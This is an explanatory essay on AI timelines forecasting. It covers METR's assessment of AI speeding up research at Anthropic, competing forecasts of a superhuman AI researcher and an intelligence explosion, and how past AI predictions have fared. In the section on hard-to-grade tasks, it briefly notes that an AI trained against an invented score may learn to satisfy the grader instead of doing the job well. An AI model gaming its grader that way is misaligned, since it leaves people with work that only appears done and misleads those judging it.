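All these calculations depend on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and until November 2026 outsiders had to guess from surveys and company statements. METR then published the results of more than eleven weeks' work inside Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

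METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR would not be surprised if the improvement were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

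The unreleased models made a large difference. On public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Claude Mythos in the spring and otherwise carried on as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal scores rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI repeatedly improving itself.)

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. But Anthropic said in the spring that the gains it could trace in Mythos came from human research, without significant help from AI. So either AI's contribution grew very quickly over the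 summer, or Anthropic underrated it, or METR's 80% is too high.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the reasons for the 80% aren't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the missing evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. So the public has an estimate from a group with a good reputation and unusual access, but can check only the part about benchmark scores.

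The result surprised people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was more surprised by their reaction than by the result, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a document about one of its models.

### From a doubled pace to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new dates based largely on it. They first separated AI's contribution from other causes and estimated that AI produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up and separate causes multiply one another, its contribution is 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which fits their figure. Taking 80% of the extra pace instead would give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference here.

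METR's uncertainty matters much more. If Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold, AI's contribution by the same calculation would be about 1.2-fold, and Greenblatt's expectation would have been right. If the pace had tripled, AI's contribution would be 2.4-fold. If the pace had doubled but AI accounted for half of the speed-up instead of 80%, its contribution would be 1.4-fold.

The speed-up of 1.7 is in overall progress, which depends on more than people's work, so it is less modest than it may sound beside the larger gains engineers have been reporting for some time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a full doubling of the pace of progress and works backward to how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

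1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Only the algorithms have sped up, so they have to make up for the compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra settles on a factor of two to three, allowing for uncertainty about METR's figures.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, doubling the output takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much.
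3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace for months, AI's help has to keep growing, so by now it might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report being about twelve times as fast, which is close to Cotra's answer. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra considers much higher or lower figures plausible, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The second step is also an assumption. If researchers' work matters more than experiments, a much smaller gain in their speed would explain the same progress.

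Lifland and colleagues then used six methods to date a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher by |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much extra speed each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
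| A simple model by Davidson, supposing that software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods that extend a recent trend mostly leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research, so if anything their dates should be too late. But nearly all of them rely on figures from Anthropic, many of them through METR, so an error in those figures would make most of the dates in the table wrong at once.

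The last method gives the earliest date but has the weakest support. The forecasters ran their model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. February 2027 is the median of this small and unusual group of runs. In the typical one, AI already has the research taste of an average human researcher at the company. When something happens that was very unlikely according to the model, the unusual runs may be right, but the model may also have left out the cause. If it did, the runs that match November 2026 are no guide to February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution was growing more slowly in the remaining runs than in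 most of the original group.

Lifland and colleagues all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist before 2028. In August, Lifland's median for automated coding alone was January 2030. By November, he expected a considerably harder milestone more than two years before that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that the report is a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but is less sure than Lifland and colleagues that progress will then keep accelerating.

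The forecasters changed some of their model's settings and parts of its structure to find out where it went wrong, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of the causes they most suspect is how the model treats AI that can do nearly all of the coding but not all of it. Each extra point on the Epoch index must also have recently brought a larger gain in research speed than earlier points did, so a model based on steadier gains would have predicted too small a gain.

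Both clues concern the period before AI can do all the coding. The group revised this part of its model in December 2025, when it decided that AI would help less at that stage and moved its dates several years later. The group estimated that AI's contribution in November 2026 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which came from the older, more optimistic model. Lifland had added extra time to his forecasts in case the new model contained mistakes, but this mistake had made the model's dates too late.

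## Which assumptions separate early dates from late ones?

Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought them together in November 2026, they agreed on much more than he had expected. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they differ mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, a difference neither of them considers huge.

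A different probability of an early explosion can still move a median by a decade. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. This example assumes that such an explosion would quickly lead to full automation. Early explosions then account for 20 of the 50 percentage points he needs by 2040, and the other 30 come from the 80% of cases without one. If he ruled out an early explosion and changed nothing else, his chance of full automation by 2040 would fall to 37.5% (30 ÷ 80), and his median would be later than 2040. If he raised the 20% to just over 50%, his median would move to about 2029.

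An intelligence explosion is one of several assumptions behind early dates. Forecasters also have to decide whether current methods can produce human-level AI, whether AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, and whether to date human-level AI by what AI can do or by what people use it for.

### Are current methods enough?

The case that current methods are enough to reach human-level AI rests mostly on their record. Companies have trained larger models on more data, then trained them further by trial and error, and the models have kept improving at a wide range of tasks. People who expect this to continue think human-level AI won't require a new idea. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed, telling the news agency AFP that making language models larger would not be enough to reach it (Fortune, 2025).

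Most respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed with LeCun. Of those asked, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. Two-thirds were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

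The 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people, who were presumably more interested in AGI than the other respondents.

The question's wording is also ambiguous. TechSpot summarized it as asking about adding more computing power and data to current models, but "approaches" could include every method in use at the time, and some respondents may have counted the new reasoning models while others didn't. The question didn't ask for a date either, so someone who thinks AGI needs one more breakthrough, and expects that breakthrough next year, would have given the same answer, "unlikely", as someone who expects to wait until 2100.

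Many respondents thought AI was missing symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought these techniques would have to make up at least half of the methods behind human-level reasoning.

AI's reasoning has improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. An AAAI respondent could reply that Lean is a symbolic system, so this is the combination the 62% were asking for. That is partly right, because Lean supplies the guarantee of correctness that AAAI's panel said language models lacked.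 But Lean only accepts or rejects steps that something else has to think of, so it is hard to credit it with half of the reasoning.

The proof is much weaker evidence against the claim that current AI can't learn as people do. Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". A new human editor learns an employer's taste over a few months of corrections, and Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI is less productive because it lacks such basic learning abilities. Robotics is a further obstacle under definitions of human-level AI that include physical work. AAAI's panel saw no intrinsic barrier to robots with human-level abilities, but said nobody could yet build one that performed at that level across a broad range of tasks.

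Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks automated AI research will find what is missing. AI currently needs far more data than people do, but Kokotajlo likewise expects this need to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research. So a forecaster can agree with the 76% and still give an early date, if they think AI can find new methods.

### Does automated research cause an intelligence explosion?

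The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

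Forecasters now argue mostly about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research without new hardware. As Erdil describes it, a company has fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data. Better AI uses both more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and this continues until efficiency has improved by many orders of magnitude. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that this would happen.

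The technologist Ramez Naam is more skeptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He thinks AI is already helping to improve AI, and that progress will be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But ideas get harder to find, and each further gain takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI merely to keep up the current pace.

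A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that every improvement in AI allows extra research that produces a further improvement g times as large. That one produces another, g² times as large as the first, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

and AI's help raises the overall pace of progress by that factor. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. On this picture, a loop that has to be five to ten times stronger has a g of between 0.1 and 0.2.

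| g | Pace of progress, compared with no help from AI | Whose estimate it roughly matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | Naam, if the loop is ten times too weak |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | Naam, if the loop is five times too weak |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | Lifland and colleagues, from METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| 0.9 | 10 times | |
| 1 or more | No limit | An intelligence explosion |

METR's assessment, published about six weeks after Naam's article, weakens his claim that there were no signs of acceleration. But even if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the feedback loop in this account is still less than half as strong as an explosion requires.

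The two sides really disagree about whether g will change, a possibility the picture leaves out. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, g falls and progress settles down. But g may also rise steeply once people are no longer involved. If AI does 90% of the steps in a research project instantly and people still do the rest, the project goes at most ten times faster. If AI does 99%, it goes at most a hundred times faster. So measurements taken while people are still involved may be a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate a lot once research is fully automated, though he isn't certain.

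Even then, computing power for experiments would limit progress, because an AI researcher has to wait for a training run to finish just as a human does. Running many more AI researchers at once may not help much either. Naam (2026) doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in ability.

Faster growth in computing power for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration that has already happened. Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but later had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason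 to give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth of experimental computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the twelvefold speed-up that staff at Anthropic reported in an informal emoji poll. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to avoid going back from the best current AI to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts those answers into a 1.3-fold speed-up of people's work but only a 1.10- to 1.12-fold speed-up of progress, which corresponds to a g of about 0.1 in the table above.

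The true figure is probably higher, as Tadepalli accepts. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out what that model was already contributing. People are also bad at answering hypothetical questions about losing their colleagues, but they are no better at judging how many times faster they work, and asking what they would give up at least makes them think about the trade-off.

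Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli another reason to doubt that AI's help is already decisive. Many people had stopped counting the company as a leading lab because they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to use their better internal models to stay ahead. Then its Gemini 4 models caught up on benchmarks. If AI's help were already decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli allows that a gap probably remains between the companies' unreleased models.

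In 2022, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents were divided. The median respondent gave the argument "about an even chance" of being broadly correct, and 54% rated it at least that likely. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and the argument was about technology in general, not only AI.

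Other specialists expect something in between. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that AI was making AI research much easier and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but he did not expect this to lead to a sudden takeoff.

The dispute over whether there will be an intelligence explosion matters most for dates in the next few years. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) suspects that people concerned about AI safety spend too much time on the question. When he introduced Naam's September article on his blog, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

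### Does skill at AI research spread to everything else?

An AI that was better than every human at AI research might still be unable to run a hospital. Forecasts of all-round superhuman AI in 2027 assume that one that could would soon follow. Mowshowitz gives the usual reason, which is that whoever has a superhuman AI researcher can use it to build better AI.

Tadepalli thinks the main disagreement between people with early and late dates is about this step, from a superhuman AI researcher to all-round superhuman AI. Suppose two forecasters, Mateo and Nora, both see a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If one is built by then, Mateo sees a 70% chance that it would lead to all-round superhuman AI before the year ends, while Nora sees a 20% chance. Mateo's overall probability of all-round superhuman AI by the end of 2027 is therefore 49%, which is within the range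 that Lifland and colleagues give, and Nora's is 14%. METR studied only progress in AI research at Anthropic, so its findings might raise the 70% that both forecasters share, but they give Nora no reason to change her 20%.

People in Nora's position usually point to tasks that are hard to grade. Training by trial and error needs a score for each attempt. Tests can grade a program and Lean can check a proof, so AI can practice both millions of times without anyone watching. Film editing and promotion decisions have no such score. If a company invents one, the AI may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the job well. Data may also be a bottleneck, because much of what experts in other fields know has never been written down, and collecting it takes time in the outside world. Tadepalli finds this argument plausible but doesn't try to prove it.

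Cindy Wu raised a similar objection to Patel on X. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague concepts into something an AI can improve at without gaming the measure, and that Patel skipped this problem by assuming AI would automate the data. His response has three parts.

First, he thinks AI researchers don't need to test AI in every profession, because they can measure proxies for general ability. These include how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity.

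Patel also argues that advances in learning methods tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also worked well for generating text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models proved useful in many other fields.

He and his collaborators compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. But most of the improvement in the data came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples. People can do that work knowing only machine learning, so an AI with the same knowledge presumably could too.

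The second of these arguments is the most persuasive because it describes something that has already happened more than once. The study of training data is weaker evidence, since filtering works only when the useful material is already in the data. If no experienced electrician has recorded how they trace a fault, filtering the internet won't recover that knowledge, and artificial examples are only as good as the knowledge used to make them. Skills also spread unevenly in Greenblatt's spring trials, where AI did far better on work that was easy to check than on a difficult research problem.

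Patel's proxies may not settle the matter either. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games store, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The game prediction is close to one of Patel's tests of general ability, although an AI could beat a game without learning it quickly. Yet Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.

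Epoch AI recorded a similar disagreement between Erdil and his then colleague Matthew Barnett in March 2025. The time they expected important milestones to take differed by a factor of two or three. They discussed whether AI would change the world mainly through superhuman researchers or through the automation of everyday tasks, and why AI still struggled with common sense and acting independently when its reasoning had improved so much. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that machines often struggle with what people find easy. Someone who takes the paradox seriously should expect superhuman AI mathematicians well before competent AI office managers, which was roughly the situation by late 2026.

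### Capability or use?

Some late dates depend on how slowly AI will spread through the economy, rather than on how slowly its capabilities will improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organizations, each of which moves at its own speed. A better model can appear suddenly, but a hospital still has to test it, train staff, change its procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

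They also think slow deployment can hold back capability. Developers couldn't perfect self-driving cars through training before releasing them, so they had to put a few on the road, learn from what went wrong and expand gradually, because mistakes could kill people. If many jobs are like driving, AI can't learn to do them well until people let it try, which also strengthens Nora's case.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about society, so AI that could do most jobs in 2030 would not refute it. The claim conflicts with the company leaders' expectation of rapid change, but not with their dates for AGI. AI's capabilities are easy to confuse with its diffusion through society. A chart of the debate about AI and jobs from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient" and Dario Amodei and Sam Altman among "the alarmed", though a person could be patient about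 capabilities and alarmed about diffusion, or the reverse. The chart divides the groups by two questions. One has a heading that covers both capabilities and diffusion, but the question itself is when AI will complete many work tasks reliably.

People in AI safety often believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will then transform the world within years. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) treats these as separate claims, since earlier technologies of comparable importance took decades to change how people lived. Someone might also agree about where AI is heading but expect every stage to take longer.

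The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that some of AI's most important effects don't depend on wide adoption. AI companies can and do use their own systems immediately. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. If a feedback loop inside a few companies is enough to produce superintelligence, slow adoption by hospitals makes little difference. Mowshowitz includes a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, among the things a timeline can date. That point could come before most offices have changed much. Slow adoption elsewhere would be reassuring only if the loop is weak or if superintelligence needs experience that only wide use can provide.

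Erdil's date is for capability or something close to it, but his standard is demanding. According to a transcript of an April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. When his colleague Tamay Besiroglu said the answer depended on what the term meant, Erdil specified "literally everything" that can be done remotely. Besiroglu's own estimate was about five years, or 20%, shorter. As with HLMI, the date depends on the last task to become automatable, so Erdil can expect most remote work to be automatable long before his median.

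By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation had moved to 2040. If the two dates refer to the same event, his forecast moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months. Patel doesn't specify in the summary of the later conversation whether "full automation" includes physical work. If it does, the shift was even larger. Most people would consider the change Erdil forecasts by 2040 rapid. He thinks progress depends on growing supplies of computing power and data as well as better algorithms. He considers the software-only explosion a serious possibility, with a 10–20% chance over the next three years, but not the most likely outcome.

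### Who holds which assumption

Surveys cover some of these assumptions directly. For others, the only evidence of what a community believes is the dates its members give or what a few prominent members have written. The table shows which kind of evidence each entry is based on. It omits machine ethicists because nobody has measured their views on any of these questions.

Machine learning researchers don't fit neatly into the third row. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to replace AI researchers only after machines could do every task. Anyone who really believes that would expect AI that excels at AI research to be good at everything else too, but only because research is among the last things it learns.

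| Assumption | Communities that tend to accept it | Communities that tend to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough for AGI | AI safety researchers (measured, but in only about seven people); staff of frontier AI companies (measured in seven interviews) | AAAI respondents (measured); academics and industry researchers in Field's survey (measured) |
| Automated AI research causes an intelligence explosion | AI safety researchers, especially the AI Futures Project (inferred from forecasts) | Machine learning researchers are about evenly split (measured in 2022); 16 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees expressed some doubt (measured) |
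| AI that excels at AI research soon excels at everything | AI safety researchers with dates before 2030 (inferred from how close together they put the two events) | Critics such as Tadepalli and Erdil (their own statements); no community's view has been measured |
| Large economic effects soon follow capability | Leaders of AI companies (inferred from public statements); AI experts expect more growth than economists do (measured) | Economists, who forecast 3.5% annual growth even if AI advances rapidly (measured); Narayanan and Kapoor (their own statements) |

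## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

Nobody can yet say whose date for human-level AI is right. But some old forecasts can be checked because their dates have passed, and many newer ones can be checked because they concern smaller milestones that AI has since reached or missed. The best-known old forecasts greatly overestimated AI progress, while most of the newer ones underestimated it.

### Simon, Minsky and Michie's survey

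Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he predicted, more famously, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced such predictions to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this one. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services. So he wasn't predicting HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people as well as better, but he was still wrong that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980.

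In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as making the even bolder prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggests the Stanford robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's own published forecast, from 1967, was also too early. He expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

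I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Other pioneers were much vaguer. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that it might take five to 500 years.

Famous quotations are a poor sample of what a field believes, because people remember the boldest ones. The only early survey suggests that researchers were more cautious. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The poll didn't measure how confident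 they were, and Michie warned that there was no objective basis for such predictions.

Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three-quarters of these forecasts had yet to be proved wrong. The 50-year deadline passed in 2022, so that is now true only of the 42% who gave more than 50 years. The people who said 20 to 50 years may not have been far off. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and anyone who thinks today's systems count as AGI would say these people missed by only a few years.

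Scoring forecasts in this way favors late dates. A forecast of human-level AI by 1992 has already failed, but a forecast of 2090 can't fail until human-level AI arrives or 2090 passes. As long as human-level AI doesn't exist, every failed forecast will have been too early, whoever turns out to be right.

### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions the paper labeled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

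The theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying did badly when tested. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts were indistinguishable from amateurs rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model. As a result, I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

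| Forecasters | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Most of the dates in the table were still in the future, so it shows which groups give early dates but can't show which are accurate.

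The joke is still partly true after the correction, since more than a third of all the predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead. That is a good reason to distrust dates based on intuition, but it isn't evidence that human-level AI is far off, because a person who says "twenty years" every year will be wrong many times and then right once. Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument for doubting experts. They argued that people develop reliable judgment when they quickly learn whether they were right, which AI forecasters almost never did. Recent forecasts of smaller milestones are starting to provide that feedback.

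### Recent milestones

Some evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups did worse on AI. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

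In October 2026, Todd compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But the comparison includes Todd's own forecasts, and Todd found that several of them had predicted slower progress than occurred. Many of the forecasts in the comparison come from LEAP, which Todd joined as a panelist in August 2025. The table combines Todd's figures with the institute's figures for time horizons.

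| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
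| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

AI passed the forecasts for mathematics and programming long before the deadline. The forecasts for time horizons were less wrong than Todd suggests. According to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, only the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was as low as three hours, the level that Todd writes most people expected and AI reached in April. The result METR published in May was still slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. But the panel misjudged the speed of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest known horizon was 1.5 hours, and panelists expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. METR reported that doubling on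 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Second, test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone could therefore be right about how fast AI was improving and still forecast far too low a score on FrontierMath.

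People who already expected human-level AI soon did better on the same test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so their timelines were closer to the AI safety community's than to those of machine learning researchers in general. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

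| Measure | Score when they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (later 24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% (later 72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
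| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Months later, most LEAP panelists predicted a lower score on it for the end of 2026 than AI had reached by the end of 2025. But the first group expected only about half the revenue that the companies went on to earn, partly because the survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old. Epoch AI calculates that tripling an up-to-date figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

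### A famous problem in mathematics

The machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey made the largest error. In December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months into an expected wait of about 29 years.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved, as an example of a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. They said only that it probably wouldn't be solved soon, because it had already gone unsolved for so long.

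LEAP's experts also underestimated the speed of progress, though by less. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median estimate for 2027 was 10%, and Todd's was 7%. An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so this result alone can't show that 10% was unreasonable. It is stronger evidence when combined with the other forecasts about mathematics and programming, nearly all of which were too low.

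In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Others expected the progress too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which was about nine months too early.

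### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, twice. In August 2026, 16 months after publishing it, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which would put AI about two to five months behind.

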